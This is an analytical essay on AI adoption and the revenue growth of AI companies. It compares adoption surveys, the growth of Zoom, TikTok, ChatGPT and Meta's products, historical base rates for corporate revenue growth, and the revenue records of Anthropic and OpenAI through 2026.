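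Even after these corrections, the surveys are inconsistent. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also found that firms where any staff used AI for their tasks employed 41% of workers. In the November 2025 worker survey, 41% of all workers said they used generative AI for their jobs. Both figures could be right only if practically everyone in those firms used it, which is very unlikely. The Census survey leaves out government employees, but they are too few to explain the difference. Many of the people who fill in the Census form probably don't know whether their colleagues use AI, or don't think that use is important enough to report.

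Surveys of executives may instead overstate use, because senior leaders may now feel pressure to say that their firms use AI, as Allen notes. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 36% of McKinsey's respondents work at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, so the McKinsey figure is a poor guide to ordinary firms. Ramp, which provides company payment cards, records actual spending, so its index doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But its customers may not be typical, and FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) warns that the index misses free tools and AI features inside other software.

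The Census series is the best guide to how many firms use AI, and the employment-weighted figures better show how much of the economy has access to it. Neither measures how deeply firms use AI, and depth is modest even in the surveys with the highest adoption. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and about nine in ten reported that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms in the past three years. In the Census supplement, 57% of firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions.

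### The "normal technology" argument

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a general explanation for this shallow use. They distinguish four stages, each with its own pace: advances in AI methods, the products companies build with them, individuals' decisions to use those products, and the changes organisations and institutions make to take advantage of them. A better model can come out every few months, but a hospital that wants to rely on it has to change its procedures, retrain staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's economic effects to take decades.

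Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical parallel is the electric motor. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, after they had redesigned buildings and work around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the comparison with the PC, because trying a chatbot costs almost nothing, while buying a computer in 1984 was a serious commitment. They argue that generative AI may well have spread more slowly than the PC when measured by hours of use.

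Medical secretaries use AI at a rate of 16.8%, against the 61% predicted from the tasks they do. Equitable Growth's summary points to sensitive records as an obstacle in such jobs, and a better model would not remove that obstacle by itself. A working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, reported by TechInformed, compared firms' expected AI use with their actual use six months later. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. If adoption were about to outpace ordinary planning, one would expect firms to underestimate it by more.

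However, use that is shallow in 2026 could still deepen quickly. Most of the surveys average over all workers, and their results would look the same if the technology were about to become much more useful.

### Replies from hardware, self-help and coding

One reply is that AI needs no new hardware from its users. Bick and colleagues offer this as a likely reason for its fast spread outside work, and the contrast with the PC supports them. But free access is just as available to an office worker as to somebody at home, and at work AI's lead was much smaller. That suggests that hardware was the main obstacle for households and only one of several for employers. (AI's suppliers need a great deal of hardware, which is a separate limit.)

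AI could also help with its own adoption. An AI system can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, convert old files and teach employees how to use it, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory. The evidence that this speeds adoption is indirect. Bick, Blandin and colleagues found that people who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks, and that use at work seemed to encourage use elsewhere. They suggest that workers make a one-time effort to learn the tool and then apply it more widely. If AI reduces that effort, use should deepen faster than it did with earlier technologies. But none of these surveys measures whether firms that use AI to install AI finish sooner, and somebody with the authority to approve a new privacy policy must still do so even if AI drafts it.

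Coding is the strongest case for fast diffusion. About 80% of computer programmers and 87% of computer research scientists use AI at work. Programmers can often test the output within seconds and choose many of their own tools, so they need less of the reorganisation that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Allen raises the possibility that a few areas such as software engineering could consume enough AI to justify the current investment, and coding tools have brought in revenue very quickly. But coding is probably unrepresentative for the same reasons that adoption was fast. Among nurses and receptionists, who work with people face to face, adoption is around 10% or below.

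On this evidence, Narayanan and Kapoor are right about most existing organisations, and their critics are right about work that is digital, easy to check and under the worker's own control. An AI-run enterprise would have more freedom than those organisations or workers because, like a new factory designed for electric motors, it would have no old organisation to convert. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms already use AI more, and Allen cites research showing a jump in the number of new AI-related businesses in 2023.

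An AI-run enterprise would still be slow to sell AI tools to a hospital that has to rebuild its procedures around them. It could avoid much of that delay by selling finished work instead. A company that hires an AI-run accounting firm gets its accounts in the same form as before and changes almost nothing except its supplier. The enterprise would still have to persuade customers to leave their current suppliers, which can be slow for other reasons.

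## The fastest product launches: Zoom, TikTok, ChatGPT and others

The products that have spread fastest were free to start using and ran on devices people already owned. They avoided the obstacles that had slowed hybrid corn and colour television, but their growth still slowed in every case. The companies count users so differently that many popular comparisons between the products are unsound.

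### Zoom

Zoom had been selling video meetings for seven years when COVID-19 closed offices and schools in early 2020. According to the company, daily meeting participants rose from at most 10 million in December 2019 to more than 200 million in March 2020 and 300 million in April. The number doubled about every three weeks until the end of March, then slowed in April to a pace that would have doubled it in about six weeks.

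Zoom's figure of 300 million counts meeting participants, so somebody who joins five meetings in a day is counted five times. Zoom had to correct a blog post that had called the participants users. Microsoft reported that its rival service, Teams, had 75 million daily users that April and more than 200 million meeting participants on its busiest day. If Zoom's users each attended as many meetings as Teams users did, its 300 million participants were about 110 million people.

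Lockdowns created a sudden need for video calls, but they don't explain why so many people chose Zoom. Teams benefited from the same shock and from Microsoft's existing office customers, yet its daily users rose less than fourfold between November 2019 and April 2020. One of Zoom's advantages was that hosts brought in new users with every meeting, by sending a link that let guests join free and without an account. In the Bass model this amounts to a very high imitation coefficient, since anyone who wants to attend has to use the host's software.

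Zoom's revenue grew by a factor of 4.3, from $623 million in the year to January 2020 to $2.65 billion the year after. That is extraordinary for a company of its size, but far less than the thirtyfold rise in participants, because most of the new use was free. Over the next three years, revenue grew by factors of 1.5, 1.07 and 1.03. It never fell, so Zoom seems to have kept most of the business it won in the pandemic. But the pandemic had brought in several years' worth of customers at once, leaving few to add. Zoom was also losing customers. In early 2024, it reported that about 3% of those who bought online, mainly individuals and small firms, left every month. That is about 30% a year, whom Zoom had to replace before it could grow.

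### TikTok

TikTok had no comparable shock at its launch. Its Chinese owner, ByteDance, released the international app in September 2017 and announced a billion monthly users four years later. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* puts the time at about 49 months. The billion excludes users of Douyin, ByteDance's separate app for China, but includes those who came from Musical.ly, a lip-syncing app that ByteDance had bought, reportedly for about $1 billion, and merged into TikTok in August 2018.

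TikTok disclosed its early user numbers in a 2020 lawsuit against the US government. It had 55 million monthly users in January 2018 and 271 million that December, nearly five times as many. Some of that growth came from its merger that year with Musical.ly, which had about 100 million monthly users at the time. Without them, TikTok's growth in 2018 would have been closer to threefold.

ByteDance also spent nearly $1 billion on advertising TikTok in 2018, according to the Wall Street Journal. That is roughly $9 for each user TikTok gained beyond those from Musical.ly, though some of the money must have been spent on people who tried the app and left. Few start-ups could have paid that much, but ByteDance already had large revenues from its Chinese apps.

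TikTok can also entertain new users who have no friends on it, because it picks videos based on what each person watches. Most social networks, such as Facebook, have little to show these users. People also reposted TikTok videos, with the logo on them, to its rivals Instagram and YouTube, which gave TikTok free advertising.

TikTok's growth still slowed steadily. Monthly users took about 5 months to double in 2018, counting the merger, and 13 months in 2019. From July 2020 to September 2021, when TikTok reached one billion monthly users, the doubling time was about 26 months. India contributed to the slowdown by banning the app in June 2020, when it reportedly had around 200 million users there.

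### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free website on 30 November 2022. A million people signed up in five days, according to a Korean news report (문, 2026, *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*).

The much-repeated claim that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months came from analysts at UBS, not from OpenAI, and Reuters reported it in early February 2023. The analysts used data from Similarweb, a firm that estimates web traffic, which put the average at about 13 million visitors a day in January. Turning daily visitors into monthly users requires an assumption about how often the same people come back. The monthly total would be far lower if most of them visited every day than if most came only once. The estimate may well be right, but it has a wide margin of error and is weak evidence of how many people used ChatGPT habitually.

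OpenAI's own series starts in November 2023, with 100 million weekly users. Weekly use is a stricter test than monthly use, so this figure and the earlier monthly figure can both be correct. But together they imply much slower growth during most of 2023 than in the first two months, and Similarweb recorded a fall of nearly 10% in the site's traffic in June 2023. Growth picked up as OpenAI improved the product. TNW's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) gives 400 million weekly users for February 2025, 800 million for October 2025 and 900 million for February 2026. The doubling times below follow from these figures and OpenAI's other announcements.

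| Period | Weekly users (millions) | Length of period | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov. 2023 – Aug. 2024 | 100 to 200 | 10 months | 10 months |
| Aug. 2024 – Feb. 2025 | 200 to 400 | 6 months | 6 months |
| Feb. – Oct. 2025 | 400 to 800 | 7.5 months | 7.5 months |
| Oct. 2025 – Feb. 2026 | 800 to 900 | 4.7 months | 28 months |
| Feb. – Aug. 2026 | 900 to 1,000 | 5.5 months | 36 months |
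| Aug. – Sept. 2026 | 1,000 to 1,200 | 1.5 months | 6 months |
| Sept. – Dec. 2026 | 1,200 to 1,200 | 2 months | No growth visible |

OpenAI gives round numbers, so doubling times calculated over shorter periods are unreliable. Over the full period from October 2025 to December 2026, the doubling time was about two years, up from seven and a half months before.

The slowdown surprised OpenAI, which had hoped for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to The Information. In late July 2026, The Information reported that ChatGPT was only then about to reach that number. The target was reasonable on the evidence OpenAI had. If weekly users had kept doubling every seven and a half months after October 2025, they would have passed a billion in mid-December. AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) cites American press reports that attribute the delay to competition.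 ChatGPT's share of chatbot app use did fall in 2025, from 69.1% to 45.3% by one estimate quoted in Fortune (2026). But a product with 800 million weekly users would probably have slowed anyway, as TikTok did.

The date when ChatGPT reached a billion users depends on the measure used. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT's app had passed a billion monthly users by June 2026, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), a post from 31 July, claims more than a billion "active users" without specifying the period. AFP notes that this total includes other products such as Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The News in Data reports that ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in August.

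The jump in September is harder to explain. OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra, a much more capable model, and students were returning from their holidays. The definition of a user may also have widened, since OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) attributes the 1.2 billion to "our collective" users. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports the newest count, from a press briefing on 2 December, as still about 1.2 billion. After two months without visible growth, the jump looks more like a one-off gain than a return to the pace of 2025.

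ChatGPT's ceiling remains unclear. Excluding the jump in September 2026, ChatGPT added the most users per month between February and October 2025, when weekly users passed 600 million. In the Bass model, that peak comes a little before half the market has adopted, so the ceiling would be slightly above 1.2 billion, which is where the count now stands. This estimate could be right, but estimated ceilings tend to land close to the current number of adopters, as Van den Bulte and Lilien found, and a new version of the product has already restarted ChatGPT's growth at least once.

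### Delivery to an installed base

Some of the products that gained sign-ups fastest were added to services people already used. Meta launched Threads, a rival to Twitter, on 5 July 2023. Anyone with an Instagram account could join in a few taps and bring along the list of people they followed. The timing was also lucky, because four days earlier Twitter had begun limiting how many posts people could read. Threads had 100 million sign-ups in five days.

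Most of the people who signed up for Threads in its first five days did not stay. Similarweb estimated that daily users on Android phones fell from about 49 million two days after launch to about 10 million a month later. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told staff that fewer than half of the people who signed up had stuck around. Meta then spent two years adding missing features and promoting Threads inside Instagram and Facebook. Meta (2025) told investors that the app had passed 150 million daily users by October 2025, more than two years after launch.

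Meta spread its chatbot, Meta AI, without a rush of sign-ups by adding it to WhatsApp, Instagram, Messenger and Facebook, starting in September 2023. It had 500 million monthly users by October 2024, when 3.29 billion people used at least one of Meta's apps every day, according to Fortune (2024). It reached a billion monthly users in May 2025, 20 months after launch. ChatGPT took more than twice as long, though its count is of weekly users. Google's Gemini, which comes with Android phones and other Google products, took about 41 months (The News in Data counts from the launch of Bard, its earlier name).

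These counts show how many people the companies can reach, but they are weak evidence that anyone chose the product. WhatsApp users who type a question into the search bar may start talking to Meta AI without having looked for it. Independent estimates can also differ greatly from the companies' own. In May 2026, Google claimed 900 million monthly users for Gemini, while Sensor Tower, using the same method for every app, estimated 662 million for Gemini and about 1.1 billion for ChatGPT. Meta hasn't published a new total for Meta AI since announcing one billion.

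Google+ is an earlier example of how misleading such numbers can be. Google launched the social network in 2011 and tied it so closely to its other services that by 2013 the company claimed 540 million monthly users. When Google decided to close the consumer version in 2018, it disclosed that 90% of visits lasted less than five seconds.

An installed base is less useful still when the new product requires more from its users. Muse, a personal AI agent that Meta launched in August 2026, had more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada by late October (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). Ten million is between 2% and 3% of the two countries' population, which is a fairer comparison than the 3.64 billion people worldwide who used Meta's apps daily by then. That is a good start for most products, but Threads had ten times as many sign-ups in its first week. A likely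 reason is that people will try a new feed of posts out of curiosity but hesitate to hand over errands and personal accounts to an agent. An AI-run enterprise that wants to do people's work for them would face the same hesitation.

### How attached users are

The best evidence of attachment would be the share of each month's new users who are still active a year later, but companies rarely publish it. The total number of active users can't replace it, because the total grows as fast when 50 million people join each month and 40 million leave as when 10 million join and nobody leaves. Once there are no new people left to try them, the first product will shrink quickly, while the second will keep its users.

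Paying for a product is a stricter test of attachment than using it. ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers in December 2026, about one in twelve of its weekly users. Faisal notes that this figure seems to have doubled since February, but that February's 50 million covered only individual plans. OpenAI also had more than 9 million paying business users in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Including them raises the February total to 59 million, so on a like-for-like basis paying users grew by a factor of about 1.7 in nine months, while weekly users grew by a factor of 1.3. Attachment was still deepening, at least among the minority who pay, while the product's spread slowed.

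OpenAI also has some evidence on free users. Friar (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, reports in *The Work Now Within Reach* that people on individual plans sent about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month, and had tried about twice as many kinds of task. Friar doesn't say whether the average includes people who stopped using ChatGPT. If it excludes them, some of the increase may only reflect light users quitting sooner than heavy ones.

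### The trouble with "time to 100 million users"

Popular charts rank products by how long they took to reach 100 million users. A typical one gives Threads five days, ChatGPT two months, TikTok nine months and Instagram two and a half years. The Threads figure counts sign-ups, while the ChatGPT figure is an outside estimate of monthly visitors. ChatGPT took about 11 months to reach 100 million weekly users, by OpenAI's count. Threads first announced 100 million daily users in December 2024, 17 months after its launch. ChatGPT would rank ahead of Threads if ChatGPT were measured by sign-ups and Threads by daily users.

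The figures also depend on the start date. Facebook took 103 months to reach a billion users according to The News in Data, but six years according to AFP. The first figure counts from February 2004, when only Harvard students could join. The second fits only if the count starts in September 2006, when Facebook opened to the general public. TikTok's 49 months would become about 85 if counted from the launch of Musical.ly in 2014, which is arguably fairer because TikTok took over Musical.ly's users.

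Counting from launch also misses late growth. Anthropic released the consumer app for its AI model, Claude, in July 2023, and two years later the mobile version had 9 million monthly users by Similarweb's estimate. A year after that it had 157 million. Claude would look slow in a ranking of launches, yet its users doubled about every three months in its third year, faster than ChatGPT's did at any time after November 2023.

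The largest distortion comes from the growth of the internet. Facebook could not have reached a billion users in 2004, because fewer than a billion people were online. By the end of 2022, more than five billion were. In the Bass model, the time a product takes to reach a given share of its market depends only on *p* and *q*. If these stay the same, a market five times larger has five times as many users at every date, even though nobody adopts any sooner. The share of the market reached is therefore the right measure of whether people have become quicker to adopt.

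ChatGPT had a billion weekly users in August 2026, about one-sixth of the six billion people then online. (TNW's "one in eight people online" is the share of the world's whole population.) Facebook reached about the same share in September 2009, when it had 300 million users. About 1.75 billion people were online then, according to the UN's International Telecommunication Union.

| Comparison | Facebook | ChatGPT |
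|---|---|---|
| Months to a billion users | 103 | 44 |
| Months to one-sixth of people online | 67 | 44 |
| The same, counting Facebook from its public opening | 36 | 44 |

ChatGPT goes from more than twice as fast as Facebook to slightly slower. The last row somewhat favors Facebook, because its user count was looser than a weekly one and it already had millions of student users in 2006. But switching to Sensor Tower's monthly estimates would shorten ChatGPT's time by only two or three months. Facebook also reached about two-fifths of everyone online by the time it had a billion users in 2012, a far larger share than ChatGPT has reached.

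This correction weakens the claim that people now adopt products much faster than they did in the 2000s, but it doesn't change how many customers a new enterprise could reach. A free online service launched today can gain a billion users in under four years with roughly Facebook's rate of adoption, because it can reach far more people from the first day.

### What a new enterprise could arrange

All these products were free to try and ran on phones and computers that people had bought for other reasons. An AI-run enterprise could easily use the same devices for anything it delivers online. But free access is more expensive to offer with AI than with a social network, because every answer uses computing power. OpenAI pays for free use partly with advertising, and a new enterprise would need investors or another source of income until it had an audience to sell to advertisers. Cheaper models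 make this easier, but a free agent that works for hours on each request would cost far more than a free chatbot.

An existing network was just as important, though each company got access to one in a different way. Meta and Google already owned theirs. ByteDance bought Musical.ly and paid for advertising on other companies' networks. Zoom reached its customers' contacts whenever those customers sent out an invitation. A new enterprise could do any of what ByteDance and Zoom did if it had money and a product that people use together. But competition law might block acquisitions, and the owners of large networks would have good reason to refuse advertising or access to a dangerous rival. ChatGPT is the best evidence that a firm can succeed without a network of its own. It spread through news coverage and people showing each other what it could do. Spreading that way requires a product that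 is strikingly better than anything people have seen.

Firms can prepare for surges in demand that they can't cause, such as the one the pandemic brought to Zoom. Zoom could take on its new users because it could add servers quickly, partly by renting them from cloud companies. AI companies can also create smaller surges themselves by releasing something new. ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users in February 2025. It had 500 million at the end of March, according to dig.watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion*. OpenAI released a hugely popular image generator around that time. An enterprise whose AI systems did most of its research might manage such releases more often, though each would still have to impress people who were used to the previous one.

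None of these conditions guarantees success. The record cases are famous because they succeeded. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was free to try and built into the social network X, but it had only 117 million monthly users in March 2026, according to a company filing that The News in Data cites. Plenty of free apps with large advertising budgets have done much worse.

The number of users may hardly matter for an enterprise that sells finished work to other firms. A thousand large companies each paying $100 million a year would bring in $100 billion, more than twenty times Zoom's annual revenue, even though the product wouldn't appear in a chart of the fastest launches. Such customers take longer than five days to sign up, and free trials and referral links would do little to hurry them.

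## How fast revenue has grown

Revenue is harder to win than users, because most people who try a free product never pay for it. It is also better documented. Researchers have yearly sales figures for thousands of firms, some going back to 1950, so they can say fairly precisely how unusual a given growth rate is.

### What is typical

Researchers usually measure a firm's growth as *g* = ln(this year's sales / last year's sales), which is 0 if sales don't change and 1.1 if they triple. Across firms in any one year, *g* follows a Laplace distribution, with density proportional to e^(−|*g*|/*b*). On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, this distribution looks like a tent with a sharp peak and straight sides, and *b* sets its width. In the early 1930s the French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's percentage growth does not depend on its size. If growth also came from many small,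 unrelated causes, *g* would follow a bell curve instead.

In *The Growth of Business Firms* (2005), Fu, Pammolli and colleagues examined all US public companies from 1973 to 2004 and 189,303 products sold by 7,184 pharmaceutical firms. They found that the tent describes only the middle of the distribution. The tails are fat, with the density falling as 1/|*g*|³, so the chance of exceeding a given *g* falls only as 1/*g*². Suppose one firm in ten grows by 1.3× or more in a year, and as many firms shrink as grow. Under a bell curve, one firm in 25 million would at least triple. Under a Laplace distribution it would be one in 1,700, and under the formula that Fu and colleagues fitted, about one in 120.

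Their explanation is that a firm is a bundle of products that grow or shrink more or less independently, so in a firm with many products the ups and downs partly cancel out. With 100 equal-sized products, a firm's growth should vary a tenth as much as with one. In the pharmaceutical data it varied more than a quarter as much, because a few big sellers dominated most firms' sales. The most extreme growth rates came mainly from small firms with one or a few products.

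Voit (2000), in *The growth dynamics of German business firms*, studied 405 companies from 1987 to 1997. The standard deviation of growth fell with firm size, so that a firm a thousand times larger had about a quarter of the spread. But among firms with fairly ordinary growth, Voit found almost no relation between size and spread. Large firms seem to have normal years much like those of small firms, but fewer extreme ones. Voit had to leave out new and bankrupt firms, which probably have the most extreme years.

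If Fu and colleagues are right, size slows a firm's growth mainly because large firms tend to sell many products. A very large firm that earns nearly all its revenue from one product can still grow or shrink as fast as a small one.

Fast growth also tends not to last. Data from the investment firm ICONIQ on fast-growing software companies suggest that each doubling of revenue cuts the growth rate by a third to a half. If the rate halves each time, revenue grows linearly rather than exponentially. For example, a firm with $1 billion in revenue that is growing at 100% a year adds $1 billion a year. At $2 billion, it grows at 50% and still adds $1 billion a year.

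### Base rates since 1950

The most useful base rates for large firms come from *Bayes and Base Rates* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026). The paper sorts US public companies by size and calculates how fast each company's sales grew over every five-year period from 1950 to 2024. It then compares these growth rates with forecasts from OpenAI and from Oracle, a software company that was expanding its cloud business to serve AI firms.

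| Starting sales (2024 dollars) | Five-year periods | Average growth a year | Standard deviation | Forecast compared | Companies that grew as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2–5 billion | 18,897 | 7.0% | 10.6% | OpenAI, 2024–29: 108% a year | None |
| $8–12 billion | 4,385 | 5.7% | 9.6% | Oracle's cloud business, 2025–30: 75% | None |
| $6.5 billion or more | Over 16,400 | Not given | Not given | OpenAI, 2025–30: 73% | None |

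The first forecast had OpenAI's revenue rising from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029, a growth factor of 2.08 a year. About 0.1% of companies had grown by a factor of between 1.55 and 1.6 a year. Mauboussin and Callahan calculate that the forecast is roughly 9.5 standard deviations above the average, which would be practically impossible if growth rates followed a bell curve. They note that the real distribution has fatter tails, so the 9.5 is better read as a sign that the forecast is far outside past experience than as a probability.

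Five-year growth does seem to have thinner tails than one-year growth. Among thousands of firms, it is fairly common for one to have an extraordinary year, but not five in a row. If the 1/|*g*|³ rule also held for five-year averages, the 0.1% of companies growing at 1.55 to 1.6 would imply that about 50 of the 18,897 periods beat OpenAI's forecast, but none did.

By a common rule of thumb, an event that has never happened in *N* trials probably has less than a 3/*N* chance of happening, which here is less than 0.02%. That is too confident, because the periods overlap. The 18,897 periods come from only 2,229 companies, and a company's growth from 1990 to 1995 is largely the same growth as from 1991 to 1996. Counting companies instead of periods raises the bound to 0.13%. Neither figure accounts for the possibility that AI firms differ from the firms in the sample.

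The compilers have a commercial interest in the subject. They work for Morgan Stanley's investment management arm, which picks shares, and Morgan Stanley was one of the banks that worked on Anthropic's stock-market listing (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*). Still, the calculation is simple, and anyone with the same commercial databases could check it. A more serious problem is that the sample contains only public companies. OpenAI is private, and Uber and ByteDance grew fastest while they were private, so the sample leaves out some of the firms that a forecaster would most like to compare.

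Organic growth at these rates is even rarer than the base rates suggest. Morgan Stanley's *Bayes and Base Rates 2.0* (2026), a follow-up by the same team, reports that most of the all-time leaders in sales growth got there by buying other companies. It also emphasises that base rates can shift, and that firms whose assets are mostly intangible, such as software companies, have shown that they can grow fast.

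### The record holders before AI

In October 2025, Epoch AI searched for the fastest cases of organic growth on record. It found four US companies in the past fifty years, other than OpenAI, whose revenue grew from less than $1 billion to more than $10 billion within three years. It also found three companies that more than doubled their revenue in a single year, starting from above $10 billion. Cheniere Energy, a natural gas exporter, is in both groups.

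| Company | Growth | What drove it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna | Under $1 billion to $18 billion, 2020–21 | Its COVID-19 vaccine | About $3 billion by 2024 |
| Cheniere Energy | Under $1 billion to over $10 billion, 2015–18 | The US natural gas boom | Slower growth, then a second jump |
| Cheniere Energy | $16 billion to $33 billion, 2021–22 | A spike in gas prices | Decline within two years |
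| Uber | Under $1 billion to over $10 billion, 2014–17 | Ride-hailing | $44 billion by 2024 |
| Google | Under $1 billion to over $10 billion, 2002–05 | Search advertising | $100 billion ten years later |
| Gilead Sciences | $11 billion to $25 billion, 2013–14 | A new hepatitis C drug | A plateau, then decline |
| Nvidia | $28 billion to about $130 billion in two years, each above 2× | Chips for AI | Became one of AI's main suppliers |

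(The thresholds appear to be in 2024 dollars. Google's revenue in 2005 was about $6 billion in the money of the time.)

Nearly all of these firms owed their growth to one product or one commodity, as Fu and colleagues' model would predict. Their later revenue depended on whether demand could last. Moderna had sold vaccines to governments during an emergency that then ended. Gilead's drug cured patients, who then no longer needed it. Cheniere's second jump in revenue came mostly from a rise in price that later reversed. Google, by contrast, sold advertising aimed at internet users, whose numbers kept growing, and it is the only one of the first four to have reached $100 billion.

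Getting from $10 billion to $100 billion took much longer. Epoch AI found seven US companies that did it in about a decade or less. Tesla and Meta took seven years, Nvidia, Apple and Amazon eight, Walmart nine and Google ten. Their median revenue growth was 1.3× a year. The only comparable foreign case it found was ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which passed $10 billion in 2019 and $100 billion in 2024, growing about 1.6× a year.

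These figures depend on the starting year. Nvidia's eight-year figure includes a long stretch of modest growth before demand for AI chips took off. Over the five years to January 2025, its revenue rose from about $11 billion to $130 billion, or 1.64× a year. That is not far below the 1.73× a year that OpenAI was forecasting for 2025 to 2030, though Mauboussin and Callahan's "none" does not show how close Nvidia came.

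Epoch AI had no complete database of company revenues. It relied largely on asking three AI models, GPT-5 Pro, Grok 4 Heavy and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and checked some of the answers by hand. It also asked readers to send in faster cases. It made at least one error, writing that Moderna, Cheniere and Uber had yet to pass $40 billion when Uber already had. Such a search can show that a company has grown at a certain rate, but it is much weaker evidence that none has ever grown faster. It missed Uniper, for example, a German gas trader whose revenue more than tripled in 2021, from about €51 billion to €164 billion. The increase came from soaring prices, not from selling three times as much gas. Uniper's costs rose with prices, and a year later the German government had to nationalise it.

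### How Anthropic and OpenAI broke the record

OpenAI looked exceptional among AI companies when Epoch AI made its list. It expected $13 billion in revenue for 2025 and planned to grow revenue 2.3-fold in 2026, 2-fold in 2027 and 1.6-fold in 2028, to reach about $100 billion. Epoch AI thought it would probably fall short, because companies usually don't grow that fast.

Anthropic then grew faster than OpenAI had planned to. Its quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third, a twelvefold increase in a year. In April, Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* reported that a search had found no company, in any industry or era, that had expanded organic revenue as quickly at that scale. Moderna grew by a larger factor in 2021, but from a smaller base and by selling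 mainly to governments, while Anthropic had many thousands of separate buyers. Uniper was larger, but its growth came from higher prices. With those exceptions, Anthropic's claim to the record seems sound.

Anthropic's quarter-over-quarter revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to the company's listing documents, as reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Compounded over four quarters, the second quarter's pace would multiply revenue by about 36, and the third quarter's by about 4.6. The slower pace is still extraordinary for a company of this size. But Anthropic added $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third, so its growth was slightly slower than linear.

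Quarterly totals are also slow to show a change, because each averages over three months. Anthropic's run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), but was only about $71 billion by the end of September. Most of the third quarter's growth had happened by the end of July, and the pace of August and September would multiply revenue by just 1.7 in a year. In October the run rate rose 14% to $81 billion, as Ehsan (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate* from an amended filing. At that pace, revenue would grow nearly fivefold in a year. Anthropic has published no newer figure, and it warned investors in the same filing that growth in the run rate will slow, possibly sharply.

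OpenAI's growth was steadier until recently. It took in $28 million in 2022, $3.7 billion in 2024 and about $13 billion in 2025. Its annualized revenue was around $25 billion in April 2026 and over $40 billion in August. In September it was almost $50 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*.

OpenAI's revenue was still roughly $50 billion at the end of November. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that this was about 20% below the company's expectations. The Journal's sources blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, adds that existing customers had not increased their spending and that revenue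 had grown 50% between the second and third quarters before it stopped growing. OpenAI replied that it was growing rapidly, its advertising business was expanding fast and the run rate of its sales to businesses had doubled in the third quarter. Those claims could be true of parts of the company even if total revenue was flat. The number of weekly ChatGPT users was also flat over the same two months, which makes the report more believable.

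### What the figures count

Anthropic and OpenAI book sales through cloud platforms differently, and two reports on OpenAI's revenue give a rough measure of how much this matters. In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, Mills put it at $50 billion. Sources said the higher figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does.

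By the usual figures, Anthropic's revenue was more than 40% higher than OpenAI's at the end of September. When both companies' partner sales are counted in full, their revenues were about equal. Most of Anthropic's current lead comes from the weeks since then.

The choice of accounting method affects growth rates less than it affects comparisons with the world economy. Booking sales in full raises each year's revenue by a similar proportion, so the growth factor hardly changes unless the share sold through partners changes. OpenAI's method, which excludes the cloud provider's cut, comes closer to value added because that cut is the provider's output.

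To calculate its run rate, Anthropic multiplies what customers paid for usage in the past 28 days by 13, then adds 12 times a month's subscription revenue. The calculation uses internal data that nobody outside the company has verified, and it can include money from customers Anthropic later finds to have broken its rules. OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates its own run rate.

A single strong month can move a run rate by billions. Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion in October, but its reported revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). If the company kept up October's pace through December, its revenue for 2026 would be only about $53 billion. OpenAI's run rate also exceeded its recent revenue. The company took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost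 three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web. That is equivalent to $40 billion a year, while its run rate was nearly $50 billion by the end of the quarter.

Subscriptions and long contracts make revenue predictable, but most of what businesses pay Anthropic depends on use, which can fall as quickly as it rose. The number of its customers that had spent at least $100,000 in twelve months grew from just over 950 to more than 11,900 in a year. Losing any one of them would do little harm, but thousands could leave at once if a rival released a model that was better at coding, because a programmer can often switch to another company's model in an afternoon.

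### One burst or a series

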